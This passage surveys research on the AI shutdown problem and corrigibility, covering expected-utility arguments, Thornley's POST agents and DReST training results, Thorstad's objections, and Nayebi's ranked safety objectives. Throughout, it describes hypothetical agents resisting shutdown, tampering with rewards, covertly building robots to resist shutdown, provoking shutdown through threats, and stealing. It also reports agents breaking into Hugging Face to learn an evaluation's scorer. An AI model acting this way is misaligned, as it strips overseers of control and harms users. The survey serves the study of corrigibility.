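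Bales still thinks that pressure for competence will probably bring AI systems closer to the expected-utility model than they would otherwise be. But he suggests that once researchers know enough about the systems' goals to make predictions with the model, that knowledge may be more informative than the model itself.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has argued since 2021 that the important question is what an agent's preferences are about. Some preferences, such as wanting a disease to be gone by 2040, concern only the future state of the world. Others, such as wanting to keep a promise, concern what happens along the way or how the agent acts now. An agent with the second kind of preference may make trades that look foolish to anyone who counts only what it has at the end.

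He illustrates this with a classroom of teenagers playing a stock-market game. They don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money, but they love making share prices hit funny numbers like 666. Anyone who wanted the pretend money could easily take it from them, yet they are getting exactly what they want. Another commenter replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players with consistent strategies. Byrnes is concerned with the earlier question of whether an AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

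The standard argument that an agent will resist shutdown assumes that the agent has preferences about the future. Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because doing so raises the expected number of games won from 900 to 970. Suppose the robot also cares about its present conduct, and considers disabling the switch as bad as winning 100 fewer games. Disabling the switch is then worth 870 to the robot and leaving it alone is worth 900, so the robot leaves it alone. If the robot cared only about following its operators' current instruction, it would not count its absence from the future as a loss and would have no reason to resist shutdown.

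Mixed preferences protect the switch only while the stakes are low. If the robot could win 10,000 games instead of 1,000, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. Disabling it would be worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 20 − 100 = 9,780, so the robot would disable it. Preferences about conduct can also turn into preferences about the future. A robot that wants to disobey as few times as possible over its lifetime might disobey once now to avoid disobeying ten times later, just as a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible would look for a socket.

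Byrnes thinks we should strongly expect powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, for several reasons unrelated to the axioms. No theorem shows that they must, however. He considers this gap an important opening for technical work on alignment, but he doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning may be a reason to think capable agents will maximize expected utility, though the theorems are not. It has a system attempt tasks many times and strengthens whatever tends to earn a high reward. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, with rewards that often depend on an automatic check of the result. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that a check at the end of the task can be enough to train small open models for long interactive tasks, without the more frequent rewards or worked examples that other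 researchers have added.

In 2026 Yudkowsky used this kind of training to answer Shah. An agent with a utility function over histories can want to make three trades, costing one cent each, that bring it back to what it first held. But suppose training grades the agent on the money it has left. An agent that starts with 100 cents and goes round once scores 97, while one that never trades scores 100, so training will favour the second. Yudkowsky thinks training in almost any such environment would eliminate agents that prefer circular trades.

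This is a better argument for the third premise than the theorems provide, because the reward restricts the utility function to something like final results. How strict that restriction is depends on the grader. If the agent passes whenever it has at least 90 cents left, three trips round the circle leave it with 91, so training does not discourage them. Training also acts only on situations that occur in it, so, as Bales notes, a system may resemble an expected-utility maximizer mainly in environments similar to those it trained in.

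As evidence from practice, Yudkowsky cites a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. One would expect this behaviour from agents that pursue a result through many steps, but it is weaker evidence that a single utility function covers what they do in different tasks. An earlier critic drew the opposite lesson from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model seemed to meet Arbital's criteria for the kind of AI that should resist correction, and the critic asked whether anyone really expected it to hack Anthropic to prevent its own retirement.

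Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's argument but separates two claims in it. The first is that agents that are good at bringing about outcomes will act more and more like expected-utility maximizers. The second is that developers will keep rewarding outcomes over long tasks. This second claim is a forecast about companies, not a result in decision theory. A developer could also reward an agent for how it works, such as staying within its permissions, though the agent might then learn to care about its conduct score and look for ways to raise it.

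## Shutdown without complete preferences, 2023–2026

No theorem shows that a capable agent must have complete preferences, and Elliott Thornley has used this gap to design agents that don't resist shutdown. He starts from three theorems about agents that do resist, which he proves in *The Shutdown Problem*. They cover more agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, who assumed an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley also asks for less than the five conditions Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, because he leaves out helpers and successors.

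### Prevent, leave or cause

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent chooses among three actions. If it chooses Leave, people keep control of the button and press it with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. The choice affects only the chance of a press, so interfering costs the agent nothing. The theorem has six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence:* the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
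- *Backward Induction:* the agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges the action by that prediction.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:* the agent doesn't care whether it tried to interfere with the button, only about everything else that happens.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:* if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
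- *Transitivity*, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- *Better Chances:* the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller chance of X.

An agent that meets these conditions reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause.

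Suppose the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 10% under Leave, 1% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a gamble between carrying on and shutting down. If it prefers carrying on, even slightly, then by Better Chances it prefers Prevent, which gives it a 99% chance of carrying on, to the other two actions. It therefore chooses Prevent.

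The First Theorem doesn't require completeness, continuity or the full independence axiom, so it applies to many agents that don't maximize expected utility. But it applies only when the agent has a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, so an agent without such a preference might still be safe.

The Second Theorem uses completeness to show how rarely an agent will lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts for its users. It can have a short life or a long one, and it discovers between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. By transitivity, it then prefers a long life with three facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with one fact. The agent can therefore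 be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long life, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of them and has a preference in at least 30.

In practice, interfering with a button takes time and energy, so an agent might have a preference and still not bother. The Third Theorem concerns agents that would bother. Write ⟨4, 5⟩ for a life in which the agent discovers four facts at the first step and five at the second, and ⟨4, shutdown⟩ for one in which it shuts down after the first step. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer ⟨3, 7⟩ to ⟨4, 5⟩, but would rather have ⟨4, 5⟩ than ⟨5, 3⟩. With complete preferences, there are three possibilities:

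- If it prefers ⟨4, 5⟩ to ⟨4, shutdown⟩, it also prefers ⟨3, 7⟩ to ⟨4, shutdown⟩. It will give up a fact now to avoid shutdown later.
- If it prefers ⟨4, shutdown⟩ to ⟨4, 5⟩, it also prefers ⟨4, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 3⟩. It will give up a fact now to bring about shutdown later.
- If it is indifferent, it will do both.

More patient agents accept larger losses of this kind, and patience helps make an agent useful. Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, which would break the third condition of the First Theorem. He doubts anyone could check whether the dislike was strong and general enough to outweigh every other reason the agent might have.

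### Free tickets

A short proof using bets shows that indifference to shutdown conflicts with sensible choices. Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences and is exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down. Someone offers it a free ticket that pays 3 if nobody presses the shutdown button and nothing if someone does. The agent can't lose by accepting the ticket, so refusing it would be a dominated strategy.

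The agent prefers carrying on with an extra 3 to carrying on without it, and it was indifferent between carrying on without it and shutting down. So once it has the ticket, it prefers carrying on to shutting down. If the chance of a press is 50% and the agent can lower it to 10%, doing so is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to an expected-utility maximizer. A ticket that paid only after a press would give the agent a reason to cause one.

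The agent would have to refuse both tickets to remain indifferent in every situation. Ordinary work involves many similar bets, because a month-long project succeeds only if the agent is still running at the end.

Utility indifference, the method from 2010 and 2015, avoids this result by recalculating the agent's compensation for shutdown whenever the stakes change. Thornley says these agents violate Option Set Independence. He thinks the approach shows some promise, despite the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

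The proof also requires the agent to be strictly indifferent, so that any bonus breaks the tie. If the agent instead has no ranking between carrying on and shutting down, it can prefer carrying on with the ticket to carrying on without it and still rank neither against shutdown.

### Lives of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. For example, a POST-agent that cares only about paperclips prefers a ten-step life with five paperclips to a ten-step life with four. It has no preference between either of these and a hundred-step life, whether that life contains one paperclip or a million. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead proposes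 ranking the shutdown instruction above every other task.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This seems to imply that a POST-agent will resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that an agent capable enough to use in the real world never chooses between definite trajectory lengths, because it gives every length some probability whatever it does. Its choices are therefore between lotteries.

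His main example is a paperclip-maker that recognizes that people want to shut it down:

| | Chance of shutdown after step 1 | Paperclips if it shuts down after step 1 | Paperclips if it shuts down after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 |

The agent loses one paperclip at the first step if it resists. Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximized its expected number of paperclips would resist. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both a short life (1 against 0) and a long one (3 against 2), so the POST-agent allows shutdown.

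Thornley calls this behaviour Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another. Deriving it from POST also requires that the agent lack preferences between lotteries unless they give positive probability to the same lengths, and that it not give anything up to change the odds among things it has no preference between. He illustrates the second condition with a shop that gives away ice cream by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours on the wheel, you won't pay the owner a dollar to make one more likely.

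Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting makes the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none, compared with some way of allowing shutdown. Thornley thinks this is almost always the case, because time and energy spent on resisting can't go into making paperclips. An exception is that the agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down.

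A more worrying exception arises when surviving would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose that surviving after resisting would show the paperclip-maker that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting is then better than not resisting if its life is long (10 paperclips against 3) and worse if its life is short, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, since surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power. In his example, feeble resistance raises the agent's chance of getting past the first step from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects the evidence to matter less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities. These are predictions about what agents will believe, and they don't follow from POST.

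### Expected utility within each length

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either take $1 now or invest for a return of $3 at the next step. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down before the next step, and investing is better if it doesn't. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

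Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) > Σ *u*ₗ(*Y*ₗ)

*X*ₗ is what X offers if the agent's life has length *l*, and *u*ₗ is its expected utility. The sum covers every length with a positive probability. Unlike an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, a neutral+ agent does not multiply each term by the probability of that length under X.

Taking the dollar is worth 1 in a short life and 1 in a long one, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

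The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences among lives of the same length satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which gives it a utility function for each length. To put these functions on a common scale, the designers train the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. The investment example illustrates the proof. Each option is a pair of utilities, the first for a short life and the second for a long one, so investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1).

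1. Construct a gamble A, with equal chances of both lengths, that is worth (0, 2.5). By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to A, since investing is no worse in a short life and better in a long one.
2. Move 1.2 units from the long life to the short one, which gives A* = (1.2, 1.3). On the common scale, the agent is indifferent between A and A*.
3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers A* to taking the dollar, because A* is better at both lengths.
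4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

A neutral+ agent therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't change the probability of shutdown at any step. It can still have accurate beliefs about its influence on shutdown, because it gives the shutdown probabilities no weight. Designers can also adjust the common scale so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were unlikely, which makes long-term investments more attractive to it.

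The agent still avoids some dangers. Thornley counts a life as over only when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so a robot wrecked by a car can have the same "length" of life as one that works. A neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, because being run over lowers its utility without changing when the signal comes.

Under Neutrality+, the agent's preferences are incomplete over the full set of lotteries but complete over the ones that Thornley expects it to face in use, where every option gives some chance to the same lengths. Among those options, its preferences violate independence instead of completeness. The design gives up less of the expected-utility model than dropping completeness suggests, because the agent still exactly maximizes a sum of expected utilities.

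### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A common objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose things it values, and so has a reason to fill those gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It holds A+, and someone offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the same person then offers to swap B for A. The agent has no preference between the options in either swap, so it may accept both and end up with A, although it could have kept A+. If it accepts each offer with probability one half, this happens a quarter of the time.

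The agent can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it may keep B but must refuse A. Sami Petersen developed a formal treatment of invulnerable incomplete preferences in 2023. In terms of whole plans, the agent can keep A+, exchange it for B and stop, or exchange it for B and then for A. The agent rules out the last plan because it is worse than the first, then picks one of the other two and keeps to it.

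Philosophers call this resolute choice, and some consider it irrational. An agent that follows the rule will refuse to trade B for A if it once had A+, but might accept if it never had A+, even though its current options are the same. Thornley replies that an engineer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can.

The rule can make an agent act, for the moment, as if it preferred a longer life, which matters for shutdown. Suppose A+ and A are short lives and B is a long one. An agent that has turned down A+ for B will then refuse to exchange B for A. Avoiding this behavior therefore also depends partly on Thornley's claim about lotteries. If every option gives every length some probability, the agent never faces a choice between definite lengths.

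### Subagents that trade vetoes

In 2019 John Wentworth proposed viewing an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents. Each subagent has its own complete ranking, and the group makes a change only if none of them objects. Such a group is safe from the money pump without any further rule, because if it holds A+ and one subagent ranks A+ above B, that subagent blocks the first exchange.

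Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that the subagents would agree to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose one subagent cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples. Half the opportunities would gain ten paperclips and lose one staple, and the other half would gain ten staples and lose one paperclip. The group turns down all of them, because one subagent vetoes each. If the two agree in advance to allow both kinds, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 more of what it cares about per opportunity. The group then trades paperclips against staples as a single agent with complete preferences would.

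Resolute choice doesn't answer this argument by itself, because the subagents strike their bargain to gain something, not to escape a money pump. There are two better replies. First, Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference, whereas Wentworth's groups keep what they have, so Thornley's agents have no vetoes to trade. Second, neutral agents aren't groups of expected-utility maximizers. Every member of such a group obeys independence, so the group's unanimous preferences obey it too, but neutral agents violate it. In the paperclip example, a subagent that valued long lives would object to allowing shutdown, yet the neutral agent always allows it.

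However, a similar bargain, known as "managing the news", does appeal to neutral agents, and it was also a problem for utility indifference. Suppose an agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps and then sees a coin toss. If the coin shows heads, the agent will earn nothing at the third step and then shut down. If it shows tails, there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down before the third step, and otherwise it will earn $3 at that step. The agent could build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown on its behalf after tails, which would reduce the chance of shutdown before the third step from 80% to 20%.

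If the robot is free, building it and not building it are both worth 2 when shutdown comes early. When shutdown comes late, the agent has seen either heads or a profitable tails. Without the robot, one in six late shutdowns follows tails, so late shutdown is worth 2.5 on average. With the robot, four in nine do, and the average is about 3.33. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, a neutral+ agent doesn't build it, because the early and late values add up to 1 + 2.33 = 3.33 with the robot and 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 without it. With these numbers, the neutral+ agent builds the robot at any price below about 42 cents.

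Once the coin has landed, the agent won't use resources to resist. The problem arises only if it can bind itself, or something it controls, in advance. Thornley thinks that such commitments will usually take a lot of resources, and that a neutral agent will choose the one that takes the least, even if it is so obvious that people notice and shut the agent down. This protection depends on a hidden commitment taking at least slightly more resources than an open one.

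### Training agents to vary their lifespans

The reward function meant to produce POST-agents is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of short games and earns less each time it repeats a trajectory length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate between lengths.

Suppose there are two possible lengths, each game is worth 1 if the agent plays it well, and each earlier choice of the same length multiplies a game's reward by 0.9. Over ten games, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 6.5, while one that picks at random each time averages about 8.0. The random agent still has to play well at whichever length it picks, because the discount applies to what it earns.

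In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way to move around small grids. The agents learned to score well on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of game length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 bit if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most that any policy could be expected to collect in a game of the same length.

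After the first tests of those agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to situations that agents haven't met in training. They trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. On new grids, DReST agents scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Usefulness compares an agent only with the best play at the game length it chose, so an agent loses nothing on this measure by choosing a short game with few coins. The higher scores therefore don't show that DReST agents collected more coins in total.

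The team also fine-tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and described the work in their forum post *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The paper reports that its fine-tuned language model achieved maximum Usefulness and near-maximum Neutrality in unfamiliar contexts.

A further test comes closer to the behaviour that matters. The models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred, which they had not practised in training. The results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* are:

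| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, the models almost never influence shutdown if one always takes their most likely choice, but Qwen still does so 30% of the time if one samples from its choices. A neutral agent would never give up anything to change when it shuts down. The training therefore weakened the models' tendency to influence shutdown in a new setting, but it did not produce the property that Thornley's proofs assume. Both models are far smaller than the leading models whose resistance to shutdown other researchers have tested.

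### What a shutdown request tells the agent

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything, so he argues that it doesn't show people would struggle to stop an AI on the verge of a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. He doesn't dispute the theorem's proof.

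A request to shut down can change the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it carries on. Suppose its plan is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 in a disaster, and the agent puts the risk of disaster at 0.1%. Carrying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, against 0 for shutting down. If its operators then urgently ask it to stop, the agent might raise its estimate of the risk to 2%. Carrying on would then be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the agent would prefer to shut down.

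Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to interfering with the button once they have asked it to stop, because interfering would then be disobedience. Such an agent violates the theorem's third condition.

The theorem still holds when a shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs. Under the same six conditions, an agent persuaded by the request would press the button itself, which is hardly a danger in an emergency. But the example works only because the agent counts the disaster as a loss. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same limit. Learning that its factory will poison a city does not lower the number of paperclips a paperclip-maker expects to produce, so it gains no reason to shut down.

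Thorstad accepts this and argues that it puts the burden of proof on the other side. Thornley gives reasons to think that agents won't always do what people want. Concluding that they would resist shutdown during a catastrophe requires assuming that they care so little about people that an emphatic warning makes no difference, and Thorstad thinks nobody has properly defended that assumption. His objection is weaker for routine shutdowns. When operators want to replace a working system with a newer one, their request isn't evidence that its current task is going badly, so the system would comply only out of respect for their wishes.

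### The cost of ignoring shutdown

Thorstad also objects to POST itself. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, so he shouldn't pay them. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

In the grid games, an agent can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short game and a hundred in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while still getting a perfect score for Usefulness. This loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

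Thornley gives an example in which a user would bear the loss. An agent can earn $1 by honest work, with a 1% chance that people then shut it down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance that they do. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Honest work yields $100 on average and theft yields $3. A neutral agent steals, because it ends up with a dollar more whether or not it is shut down.

He denies that the agent makes the tax evader's mistake. The evader prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, whereas a POST-agent has no preference between running longer with less and shutting down sooner with more. This defends the agent as consistent, but its user would still rather have the $100.

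The size of this loss depends on what determines how long the agent runs. If operators keep it on while it does useful work, and nothing it does affects their decision, it can invest and plan like any other agent. The loss appears when the agent's conduct determines whether they keep it on, as with the theft. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it will allow, and retraining it to count theft as bad, so that stealing is worth 0 instead of 2 at the first step. The agent then chooses honest work for either run length. Operators can repeat this for each new kind of recklessness if they notice it and the damage before shutdown is small enough to accept.

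## Corrigibility through ranked or rewritten objectives, 2023–2026

Thornley's agents accept shutdown because they have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. Other researchers have kept agents that have complete preferences and maximize a score, but changed what the score measures.

### Agents with one safe goal

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People control the shutdown button and press it once the agent finishes a task, so the agent works in order to be switched off. If it becomes able to press the button itself, it shuts itself down, which warns its developers that it has gained a dangerous ability. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, this agent expects to score more when it is off than when it is running.

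The main objection is that the agent has a reason to provoke a shutdown. If finishing its task gives a 60% chance that people press the button today, and threatening to cut a hospital's power gives a 95% chance, the agent will make the threat. People can end the threat by pressing the button, but an agent that expects them to ignore threats has a reason to do some damage first.

In 2024 the alignment researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. His agent tries to keep a chosen person or group, its principal, able to understand and correct it, and does other work only because the principal asks for it. It has no reason to cause a shutdown the principal doesn't want, and no second goal, such as making money, that it could pursue better by weakening the principal's control.

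The goal in Harms's proposal is hard to specify. There is no agreed mathematical definition of being able to correct an agent, and a maximizer could exploit a flawed definition. For example, an agent scored on how often its principal corrects it would have a reason to make mistakes.

### Nayebi's five objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks several objectives instead. It starts with a proposition about agents that maximize the discounted total of a single reward. The proposition concerns decision problems with three features:

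- One action shuts the agent down, after which its reward is always 0.
- Another action tampers with the reward, fixing every later reward at more than twice the highest ordinary one.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

No single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 conditions across all such problems. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering sets them to 2.1, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Tampering is then worth 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21 and not tampering at most 10, so the agent tampers. The agent also resists shutdown whenever it expects a positive total from continuing. For catastrophes, the proof uses a problem in which the agent can reach a large reward only through a catastrophic state.

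This result depends heavily on Nayebi's assumptions. The agent tampers because it counts the overwritten reward as a gain, like the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. Their realistic agent, which evaluates the future by its present utility function, wouldn't tamper.

Nayebi's own agent has five objectives, in this order of priority:

| | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
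| 2 | Access to the off switch | 0, minus any expected change in whether the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | 0, minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply works |
| 5 | The task | Between −*B* and *B* |

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. The weights fall steeply enough that success at the task never makes up for failing to defer.

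For example, suppose an agent gives deference a weight of 11 and its task a weight of 1. Deference scores 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone, while task scores range from −10 to 10. Waiting scores at least 11 − 10 = 1 in total, and acting alone scores at most −11 + 10 = −1, so the agent always waits. If the task could score 100, acting alone could score 89, so the method needs a limit on the task's value.

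With all five objectives, the weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ must decrease and satisfy

*w*₁ > *w*₃ + ½*w*₄ + *Bw*₅

*w*₃ > ½*w*₄ + *Bw*₅

*w*₄ > 2*Bw*₅/*m*

where *m* is the smallest impact above zero that the caution score can register. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy is then to wait for approval, leave the switch working, send only true messages and keep impact to a minimum. Among the policies that do all this, the agent chooses the one that is best for the task.

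The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or lacks information that the agent has. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the AI did best by sometimes bypassing the human. Nayebi's agent always asks the human, but it can also send messages. It will tell her which kind of code it has if doing so carries no impact penalty, because she then makes better decisions.

### Whether ranking leaves the expected-utility model

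A weighted sum is a single utility function, so Nayebi's agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity. Its ranking of objectives holds when the outcomes are certain, but not when it chooses between gambles.

For the agent with weights of 11 on deference and 1 on the task, obeying and completing the task scores 11 + 10 = 21, obeying with a task score of 0 scores 11, and disobeying and completing the task scores −1. A gamble that yields −1 with probability *p* and 21 otherwise is worth 21 − 22*p*. This equals 11 when *p* is about 45%, so the agent would accept nearly a 45% chance of disobeying rather than obey for certain with a task score of 0. Raising the weight on deference to 1,100 lowers that figure to about 0.45%, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

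In the single-round game, the agent itself chooses whether to wait, so it never faces this gamble. Over many rounds, an action in one round can change the chance of disobedience in a later one.

An agent with strict priority would compare the chances of disobedience first and consider the task only if they were equal. It could satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but it would violate continuity, because no gamble with any chance of disobedience is as good as certain obedience. In practice, two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task would almost never affect the agent's choice. If sending an email used enough battery power to raise the chance of missing a shutdown command by one in a billion, the agent wouldn't send it, however useful the email was.

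In the workshop version of February 2026, Nayebi notes that the objectives are combined linearly but argues that the gaps between the weights keep the proposition about single rewards from applying. The weights alone can't do that, because the weighted sum is itself a single reward. If an action could replace the sum with a number more than twice as large, a patient agent that counted the new number as reward would take it. The workshop version adds a penalty for changing the agent's objectives, but this helps only if the penalty exceeds everything the agent would gain afterwards.

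### Learning errors and longer tasks

In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and its planning would be imperfect. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its estimate of the weighted sum. The three Δs measure how far the weights exceed their minimums. The result therefore explicitly covers approximate maximizers, which few results on corrigibility do.

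Suppose task scores range from −1 to 1, impact is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 44, 30, 17, 12 and 1. The Δs are then 40, 20 and 10, and their reciprocals add up to 0.175. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 0.175, or about 0.9%.

But the weights also magnify errors. If the system misjudges deference by 0.01, the error in the weighted sum is 0.44, and the bound rises to about 31%. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't help, because the error grows tenfold too. The paper's abstract refers to mean squared error, but the proof requires the error to be small in every possible history. A trained model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, such as an emergency in which people want to shut it down.

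The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because a violation now may lead to gains later, and the weights must make the immediate loss larger than the total discounted future gain. Nayebi gives a discount factor below 1/3 as sufficient when impact is all or nothing, but the stated conditions require a factor below 0.1. The weights add up to more than 4.5 times *w*₄, and Δ₃ is at most *w*₄, so Δ₃ can exceed the future term only if 1 > 9γ/(1 − γ), which means γ < 0.1. Such an agent gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one. For cases where impact is not all or nothing, Nayebi proposes capping rewards but does not work out the details.

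The bound for *T* rounds also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with *T* terms. When γ is just under 0.1, this factor exceeds 11,000 after five rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are tiny.

A corrigible agent can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent's action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, but the human always approves the action. He proves that in a single round, an error-free agent has non-negative expected value for people if shutdown does too and the human stops every plan she expects to be worse than shutdown. The corresponding condition for many rounds can be met only if the task always gets the highest possible score and the agent makes no errors.

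The fourth of the 2015 conditions, that successors must also be corrigible, holds by construction, because the action that creates a new agent copies the five objectives into it.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

A hacker could replace the five objectives, so developers might want a program that checks whether an altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every agent and environment. For any program P, someone could build an agent that does nothing but run P, then disables its off switch if P finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The proof doesn't involve utilities, so it applies to agents whether or not they maximize expected utility. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

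Checking whether an agent is safe becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps. The checker simulates the agent many times and estimates how often it commits a violation within those steps. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of time and can reveal only the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and not the agent's weights or its users' data. But his proposition defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation, whereas the test in his proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that disabled its off switch in one run out of ten would usually pass, as would one that waited until after the test to disable it.

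The 2025 paper describes the framework as implementable and proposes measurements for current language models, such as using the probability of a stop signal to measure deference. The later workshop version presents the framework as a formal solution and cautions that it is not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs". The 2025 paper measures the agent's impact against an unchanged world, which penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. The workshop version instead compares the impact with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

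### An infinitely important command

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for strict priority among objectives. Utilities are non-Archimedean if some differences between them are infinitely larger than others. As in the off-switch game, the paper's robot tries to maximize a human's utility, which it learns from her choices.

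A robot that is uncertain about a human's utilities has a reason to defer to her, even if she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utilities from 30 of her noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those utilities never deferred.

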